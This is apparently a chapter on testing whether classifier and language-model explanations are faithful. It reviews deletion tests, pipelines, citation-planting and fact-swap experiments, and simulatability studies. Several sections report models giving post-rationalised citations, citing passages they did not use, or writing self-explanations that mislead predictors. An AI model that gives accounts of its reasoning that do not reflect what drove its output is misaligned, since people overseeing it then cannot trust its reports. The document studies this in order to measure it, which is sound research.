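In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), deleting every passage that a content-safety model had cited lowered the probability of the label "unsafe" by 0.439 to 0.808, depending on the training and test data. The effect grew as more passages were deleted, as expected if the model relied on them. But deleting more of any text also tends to have a larger effect, so even a large fall must be compared with the fall from deleting the same amount of other text to separate the two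 explanations.

Random text can mislead a classifier. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) tested a classifier that reads a passage together with the parts of it that conflict. Accuracy was 0.653 with the correct parts and 0.515 with random ones of the same length. A separate classifier, trained on the passage alone, reached 0.619. Compared with that classifier, accuracy was 0.034 higher with the correct parts and 0.104 lower with the random ones, so most of the 0.138 gap came from the harm done by irrelevant text. In a sufficiency test, random sentences may likewise score badly because they point to another label, which makes the cited sentences look better than they are.

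### Objections to deletion

The most common objection is that an article with sentences removed is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) notes that the classifier is also unlikely to meet such texts in real use. The probability may then fall because the text is disjointed, even if the missing sentences did not matter. This problem especially affects sufficiency, since two isolated sentences look even less like an article than an article with two sentences missing.

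A random control answers part of the objection because it damages the text to a similar degree. Another reply is to remove only part of the information in each word. The "soft" versions of the tests do this by randomly setting some of the numbers in the word's embedding to zero. In the comprehensiveness test, a word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers, and in the sufficiency test it keeps about 80%. The soft tests require access to the classifier's internal representations and an importance score for every word, but a justification supplies only a list of cited passages. If a developer gives cited words a score of 1 and all others 0, the soft comprehensiveness test erases the cited words completely, much as deletion does.

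ROAR, an older method that DeYoung and colleagues compare with theirs, retrains the model on the cut texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model is a different classifier from the one that assigned the label. For news articles, rewriting a sentence may be better than deleting it. For example, an editor could change "faced a wave of Russophobia" to "faced a series of cancellations" and leave an article that still reads normally. This takes more work, and the editor has to avoid adding evidence for another label.

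Repeated evidence causes a different problem. The people who marked evidence for some of ERASER's datasets had marked enough to support the label but not everything that did, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for part of the test data. A justification of 80 words has the same limitation. If it cites one of several sentences that make the same point, deleting that sentence may change nothing, because the classifier can use the others. This example is illustrative:

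| Deleted from "Killing Russian Culture" | Probability of the label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The sentence on a wave of Russophobia | 0.87 |
| The sentence on dead artists as victims of Russophobia | 0.88 |
| Both sentences | 0.35 |

When two sentences in an article make the same point, deleting only one may leave the label unchanged, so neither seems to matter. The test should delete the cited passage together with every other passage that makes the same point. Someone should choose these passages by reading the article before running the classifier, because a developer who tries combinations until the label changes will nearly always find one, and it may have nothing to do with the justification.

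Some classifiers give no usable probabilities. A language model accessed through a company's service may return only a label, and any confidence score it adds may not match how often it is right. The tests can count how often the label changes instead, as Sun does for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) compares the labels after deletion with the classifier's original labels, including the wrong ones, because the aim is to explain what the classifier did.

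Measuring only accuracy after deleting words can hide most of the deletion's effect on the labels. In Patil's deletion experiment, removing supporting words barely lowered DeepSeek's accuracy compared with removing random ones. Yet about 7.3% of its labels were different: 276 correct labels became wrong and 230 wrong ones became correct. This shows that DeepSeek was sensitive to the supporting words, but not that its explanations named the words it relied on, because the supporting words came from outside classifiers.

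Counting label changes is also less precise than measuring the label's probability, which may fall from 0.90 to 0.55 without changing the label. A developer can keep deleting text until the label changes and record how much was deleted, or run the model many times on each version of the article and use the share of runs that return the label as a rough probability. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that explanations that score best on the amount of text needed to change a label can score worst on sufficiency.

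These tests apply to passages and, according to the survey, are unsuitable for explanations in prose. For example, a justification might cite the sentence about Gergiev as an example of Western hostility. If the classifier reacts only to his name, deleting the sentence will lower the label's probability and the citation will pass the test, even though the stated reason is wrong.

### Classifying from selected passages alone

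Developers can also build the link between evidence and label into the system by using a select-then-classify design. One model picks passages from the article, and a second model assigns the label after reading only those passages. DeYoung and colleagues call such systems "inherently faithful" because we know which text the second model used. The rest of the article can affect the label only by influencing which passages the first model picks.

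This can make the labels less accurate. The table compares a pipeline of two separately trained models with a classifier that read the full text. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gaps in their scores are only a rough guide to the loss in accuracy. The first two columns of scores are macro-F1, and the last shows how well the selected words matched the words people had marked.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Full text | Selected passages only | Match with human evidence (F1) |
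|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 327 | 0.870 | 0.877 | 0.812 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 303 | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.970 | 0.860 | 0.145 |
| e-SNLI, pairs of short sentences | 16 | 0.960 | 0.733 | 0.701 |

Selection did not lower the pipeline's score on FEVER, where it found most of the marked evidence. Film reviews are a better guide to opinionated news articles because they are long and contain opinions throughout. On the reviews, the pipeline's score fell by 11 points, and few of the words it selected matched the words people had marked.

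The guarantee covers only the second model. The selecting model reads the whole article, and nobody knows why it chose the passages it did. The name "Gergiev" could lead it to pass on the sentence about a wave of Russophobia. The second model would then assign the label on good evidence, but the name would already have decided that label. This is most likely when developers train the two models together, because the selecting model can learn to pick whatever passages lead the second to the right label. DeYoung and colleagues note that their description assumes two independent models. Training the models separately removes the pressure to select passages this way, but the choice of passages still needs its own deletion test, with the selecting model reading the altered article.

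Selecting passages can also remove context that a label depends on. For example, the second model may receive a quoted complaint about Russophobia without the rebuttal that follows it. A retriever that searches for sentences similar to a label can't be used unchanged, because the label is not yet known. It would have to search once for each narrative on the list, and would return passages for all of them.

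### Reasoning before marking propaganda

In ReCoT, which Afroz and colleagues released in October 2026, a model checks an article for one propaganda technique at a time. It reasons in numbered steps, decides whether the technique is present, and then copies out any passages that use it. Afroz and colleagues argue that an explanation is trustworthy only if the reasoning determines the decision, and they contrast ReCoT's reasoning with explanations written after the decision, such as those in *PropXplain*.

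The system improves its reasoning without human-written explanations. It starts with one attempt at each training article. In each of 25 rounds, it tries again, using two earlier attempts at other articles as examples, and keeps the new attempt if its passages match those chosen by the annotators better than the previous attempt's did. Attempts that have improved are more likely to serve as examples later. For a new article, the prompt includes a few of the refined attempts.

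Afroz and colleagues tested ReCoT on 1,266 articles about two political controversies in India, and on PTC, an older collection of news articles on many topics. The scores are F1 averaged over the techniques, with partial credit for overlapping passages.

| Method | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, step-by-step prompt | 0.285 | 0.186 |
| Mistral, one example in the prompt | 0.318 | 0.200 |
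| ReCoT, best result | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

ReCoT clearly improves on ordinary prompts for the Indian articles, but on PTC it only matches a prompt with one example. Afroz and colleagues suggest that ReCoT's examples help most when they cover the same events as the new article.

None of these scores shows that the reasoning determined which passages the model marked. The reasoning comes first, so it could have done so, but the model also has the whole article available and may mark the same passages it would have marked without the reasoning. The gains from refinement don't show it either, because the examples contain both reasoning and marked passages, and either could have produced the gains.

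One published example gives reason to doubt that the cited passage drove the label. The technique is the straw man, which means misrepresenting opponents' views to make them easier to attack. The model writes that a phrase about a protester could be a straw man if it attributes to her an extreme view that may not be accurate. It never establishes whether the phrase does so, but concludes in the next line that propaganda is present. It then marks that phrase, which is mostly right, with an F1 of 0.706 for the article.

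Afroz and colleagues report passage scores and human ratings, but no test that deletes or alters the reasoning to see whether the marked passages change. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which blocks a model's attention to its written reasoning and measures the effect on its answer.

### Classifying through yes-or-no questions

Information Pursuit replaces the article with a short list of answers to questions about it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare how Russian and Ukrainian state media write about Crimea in English, with the outlet's country as the label. GPT-5-mini wrote 19 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the article describe Crimea as part of Russia?", and answered them for each article. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then predicted the country from the questions and answers alone.

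The system asks ten questions per article, one at a time, and chooses each in light of the answers so far. It looks for the question that should leave the least uncertainty about the label, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of country y. With two countries, H is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Because the answer to a candidate question is not yet available, the system averages H over 16 sample answers to each question.

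Suppose, for example, that the two countries are equally likely so far. Answering whether Crimea is part of Russia would move the probability of "Russia" to 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits either way. Answering whether the article mentions Sevastopol would move it only to 0.6 or 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits, so the system chooses the question about Crimea's status.

That question came up for 93.9% of the articles, and one about whether the article mainly discusses diplomatic negotiations came up for 85.7%. Since the system asks 10 of the 19 questions each time, random selection would include each question for about 53% of articles. The system chose both questions well above that rate because it expected their answers to be informative, but the rates don't measure whether those answers changed its prediction or whether the prediction was right. A useful accuracy figure would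 have to be calculated separately for each country, because about 98% of the English-language articles in the two collections are Russian.

The design guarantees that the label comes from answers that a person can read and dispute. It also makes deletion tests more reliable. A developer can remove one answer and rerun the prediction, and the shorter list will not be unusual input, because the predicting model already works with lists of every length up to ten. The answers may still be wrong, since GPT-5-mini reads the article without supervision and cites no passage for its "yes" or "no". The predicting model may also weigh the answers in ways nobody can see, and the explanation can never include a reason that is missing from the question list.

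A question can separate two groups of articles without being evidence for a narrative. Whether an article discusses negotiations may help to identify the outlet, but it does not show which side's account the author promotes. For narrative labels, developers could instead ask one question for each part of the label's definition. A fixed rule could then assign "The West is Russophobic" only if the answers about the hostile reaction and its cause are both "yes", with a cited passage for each. Because this rule replaces the predicting model, readers can see exactly how the answers produce the label, and developers need deletion tests only to check whether each answer depends on its passage.

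## Testing what a model says about its own reasons

A separate writing model that sees only the article and the label cannot report the classifier's reasons. But if the classifier is a language model, developers can ask it directly. Its answer may draw on information about the decision that an outsider doesn't have, but it may also just describe what a good reason would be. Researchers have tested this by checking whether a model's citations show where its answers came from, and whether its explanations help predict its later behaviour.

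### Citations that follow a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document helped to produce the statement. Nobody can observe that effect directly, so they tested one of its consequences. If a model really took a statement from one document, adding irrelevant text to another should not move the citation, provided the answer stays the same. The experiment had four steps:

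1. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages each and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered document among its sources.
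4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the first answer had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the first answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The altered documents contained the planted phrase but no facts connected to it, so Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model was often matching words. They describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised. That figure is how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase, in the condition where it did so most often, and not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

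*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

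They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, which is to run the same test without the planted words and subtract the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

These are the results for relevant passages that the first answer had not cited:

| Questions | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
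|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three datasets, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven.

### Why 57% and one in seven differ

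The control does not explain the gap. For relevant passages, the control rate is 0 because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model was set to give the same output for the same input. It therefore repeats its first answer, which did not cite the passage. For random documents, the control rate was 0.2%.

The control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for something else. Because the researchers selected passages that the answer cited, these passages appear in 100% of cases without the planted words. With the planted words, they appear in 79% to 90% of cases if citations anywhere in the new answer count, which could be mistaken for an effect of the planted words. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted phrase, which should avoid this error.

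For random documents, the two studies nearly agree. On Natural Questions, which both used, the rates were 12% and 10.8%. The large gap is in the relevant documents, and the studies differ in several ways that could have produced it:

- Wallat and colleagues counted only the new answers in which the old phrase reappeared, which was 63% to 70% of them. If the other answers never cited the altered document for the phrase, counting them too would lower 57% to about 36–40%.
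- Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original.
- Command R+ has about 14 times as many parameters as Qwen and had special training in citing documents.

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Another weakness of both studies is that, once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs.

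They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The training did not make citations more faithful. The agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant change was for the worse. The study could have detected a difference of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own. The result is still unsurprising, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited.

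### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

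The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, so readers can't use a citation to tell whether an answer came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an entailment classifier did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory, and they attribute this to how models choose citations. Their explanation is right for unaltered passages, because the memory and the passage agree and the classifier has nothing to detect. In their experiment, however, the cited passages no longer contained the value in the answer. A good classifier should have rejected those answers, so the one they used was evidently also weak.

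Several details of the test affected the results:

- The researchers at first changed the passages but not their titles, and correcting this roughly halved the rates.
- Larger changes made models fall back on memory more often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200.
- The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often noticed the change. In about a quarter of its cases it gave the false value, added the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong.

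van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the cause. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected, which suggests that citing may run alongside answering rather than follow from it. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the separation remains a hypothesis. It would, however, explain why four copied words can move a citation.

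### What carries over to article labels

All of these experiments concern factual questions, but the general risk also applies to labels, because a classifier can choose a label first and then look for a passage that agrees with it. Name matching is a particular concern for narrative labels because, like similarity search, it ignores whether a sentence supports or rejects the narrative.

The rates do not carry over to article labels. They vary fivefold between datasets for a single model, and a label differs from a factual answer in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A model may have memorised the capital of Germany, but it is less likely to have memorised the label of a particular article. But it may have learned about Gergiev's politics or the outlet's style in training, and either could lead it to a label before it uses the evidence.

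The planting test is also harder to interpret for labels. If a researcher copies "faced a wave of Russophobia" into the last sentence of "Killing Russian Culture", that sentence becomes real evidence for the label, so a model that cites it is correct. Changing a fact is more promising, but a label doesn't depend on a single date that an editor can replace, so the editor has to change what the author claims.

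### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

Explanations can also be tested without citations, by checking whether they are *simulatable*, meaning that they help someone predict what the model will do with a different input. If a classifier really labels articles by what the author blames for the cancellations, anyone who knows this should be able to predict the label of an article whose author blames something else.

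Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records about such things as health, income and employment, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The test worked like this:

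1. A model reads a description, for example of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case. For the six tables, this is a real record that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
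4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

With 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, they calculated a normalised gain:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. The gain is the share of wrong predictions that explanations corrected, after subtracting any new errors they caused. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 0.704 to 0.812, so the gain is 0.108/0.296, or 36.5%. This was the highest of the 18, and the lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B, so every model's explanations helped on average.

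Some explanations also misled the predictors. For the ten models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other path, it chose to swerve into the men.

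The results were weakest on the tasks most like labelling news. The average gain on the moral dilemmas was only 6.0%, and it was negative for all the Gemma models, so their explanations made predictions worse. In a smaller test on written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Narrative labels also depend on interpreting a text about a contested subject, so explanations for them may not produce gains of around a third.

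### Does the model know more than an outsider?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% when they had explanations. Any sensible argument for the first answer might have produced part of this reduction.

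To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
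| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanation was better than outsiders' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. But outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it came from reasons that another capable model could supply. The outsiders had also worked through each case and reached the same answer. A model that explains a label it was given without working through the case, especially a wrong label, may do worse.

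### Written reasons and highlighted evidence

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared a model's written reasons with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that influenced an answer. They obtained the attributions by altering parts of a passage and observing the effect on the output, much as deletion tests do. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. This table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

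| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasons written after the answer, as justifications usually are, helped little. Quoting the most influential sentence helped three to five times as much. The result for reworded evidence also matters for systems in which a second model turns deletion-test results into prose. The second model has information about the classifier's decision, but its rewording may lose much of that information, so the system should also show the original sentence.

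Step-by-step reasoning did best, but not necessarily because it contained more information about the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models' answers. Some of the reasoning also revealed the answer to the next question. One example included the statement that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded.

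Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations helped more than their reasoning did. The reasoning was more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. The tasks also differed, and any explanation that covers a passage well helps with a new question about that passage. Developers would therefore need to test both explanations and reasoning to know which works better for labels.

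### The case against self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and gives three reasons to doubt their faithfulness. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and cannot observe how that process works. Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. Models also tend to agree with users, invent details and repeat biases, which can produce coherent but misleading explanations.

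*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) supports the last point with a test of models that judge summaries. The researchers kept the summaries the same but changed their source labels, sometimes swapping them or adding a meaningless badge. The models' judgments and explanations shifted towards the labels. Having the models record their evidence before scoring made them much less sensitive to the labels. A news classifier might also do better if it had to list the supporting passages before choosing a label.

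The strongest reply to the claim that models have no access to their own decisions comes from the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. If the claim were true, a model's explanations should predict its behaviour no better than an outsider's, but they did slightly better in all five model families. One of these was Gemma 3, whose models write no separate reasoning that they could consult. The advantage counts against the claim, but it is too small to show that models have much access.

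The objection that asking for an explanation changes the answer is easier to address. Developers can ask for an explanation every time and test the system that way, or record the label before they ask. The risk of misleading explanations is a reason to measure how often they occur.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the tests, in particular those that alter the input:

| Doubt about the tests | Possible reply |
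|---|---|
| A model can give different answers to the same input. | Run it repeatedly. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness limits the gain to 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. |
| Small changes in wording, even a missing comma, can change the answer. | Compare each edit with harmless edits of the same size. Rewording the prompt changed the gain for Qwen 3 32B only slightly, from 26.3% to 29.9% across three versions. |
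| A model may ignore the input and answer from its own knowledge. | If an explanation credits a passage that has no effect, the test has found an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this interpretation. |
| Altered texts may be unnatural or contain patterns that a model can exploit. | Use real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did with their tables. This is much harder with news articles. |

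The doubt about altered texts is most serious for article labels. Unlike two patients, who can differ only in age, two real articles almost never differ in only one claim, so someone has to write the altered version.

Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour, out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Yet an explanation that helps an analyst predict when a classifier will change its label is useful even if it does not describe the internal process. But a wrong explanation can also predict well. If nearly every article that names Gergiev also blames Russophobia, "the author blames Russophobia" will predict the labels of a classifier that responds only to his name. A test can reveal the error only if it includes articles that do one and not the other.

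Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather treat explanations as arguments for a person to examine, and judge them by whether they help people make good decisions. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires testing faithfulness.

### A version for news

A developer could combine these ideas in a test for article labels. I​t would check whether a justification helps to predict how the classifier responds when the cited passage changes:

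1. The classifier labels an article and writes a justification that cites passages.
2. An editor writes several altered versions. Some change what the cited passages claim, and others make changes of a similar size elsewhere.
3. A predictor, either a person or a model, sees the original article, its label, the label's definition and one altered version. It predicts whether the label will stay the same. A separate predictor does the same with the justification.
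4. The classifier labels each version several times, and the developer takes its most frequent answer.
5. The developer calculates the normalised gain, then repeats the test with a justification from a second model that saw only the article and the label.

Suppose the justification for "Killing Russian Culture" is that the author puts the cancellations down to a wave of Russophobia. This illustrative table shows what two classifiers would do:

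| Change to the article | Prediction from the justification | Classifier that relies on the stated cause | Classifier that relies on "Gergiev" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author blames the invasion for the cancellations | Label changes | Changes | Stays |
| Another conductor's name replaces Gergiev's | Label stays | Stays | Changes |
| Another concert hall replaces Carnegie Hall | Label stays | Stays | Stays |

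The justification predicts every result for the first classifier but only one for the second. Changing the concert hall does not distinguish the two classifiers, but the test needs harmless changes like this one. Without them, a predictor could succeed by always expecting a new label.

As in a deletion test, the edit has to cover every passage that makes the same point, including the headline. Otherwise the classifier can correctly keep the label because an unedited passage still supports it, much as models in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues could find the original date in an unedited title. The changes should also be believable, because a model that remembers the real events may notice them. Using articles published after the model's training would reduce this risk.

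Here is an illustrative result for 400 altered versions:

| What the predictor received | Correct predictions | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| No justification | 260 (65.0%) | – |
| Second model's justification | 302 (75.5%) | 30% |
| Classifier's own justification | 316 (79.0%) | 40% |

Both justifications help, but only the 10-point difference between them suggests that the classifier has some information about its own decision. That difference comes from 14 predictions, so the developer would need more articles to be sure of it. A justification that only restated the label would score close to zero, because the predictor already has the label and its definition.

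Individual justifications can be unfaithful even when the average gain is high, so the developer should also read the ones that misled the predictors. If the classifier's own justifications are no better than the second model's, the system should present them as arguments for the label, not as the classifier's reasons.
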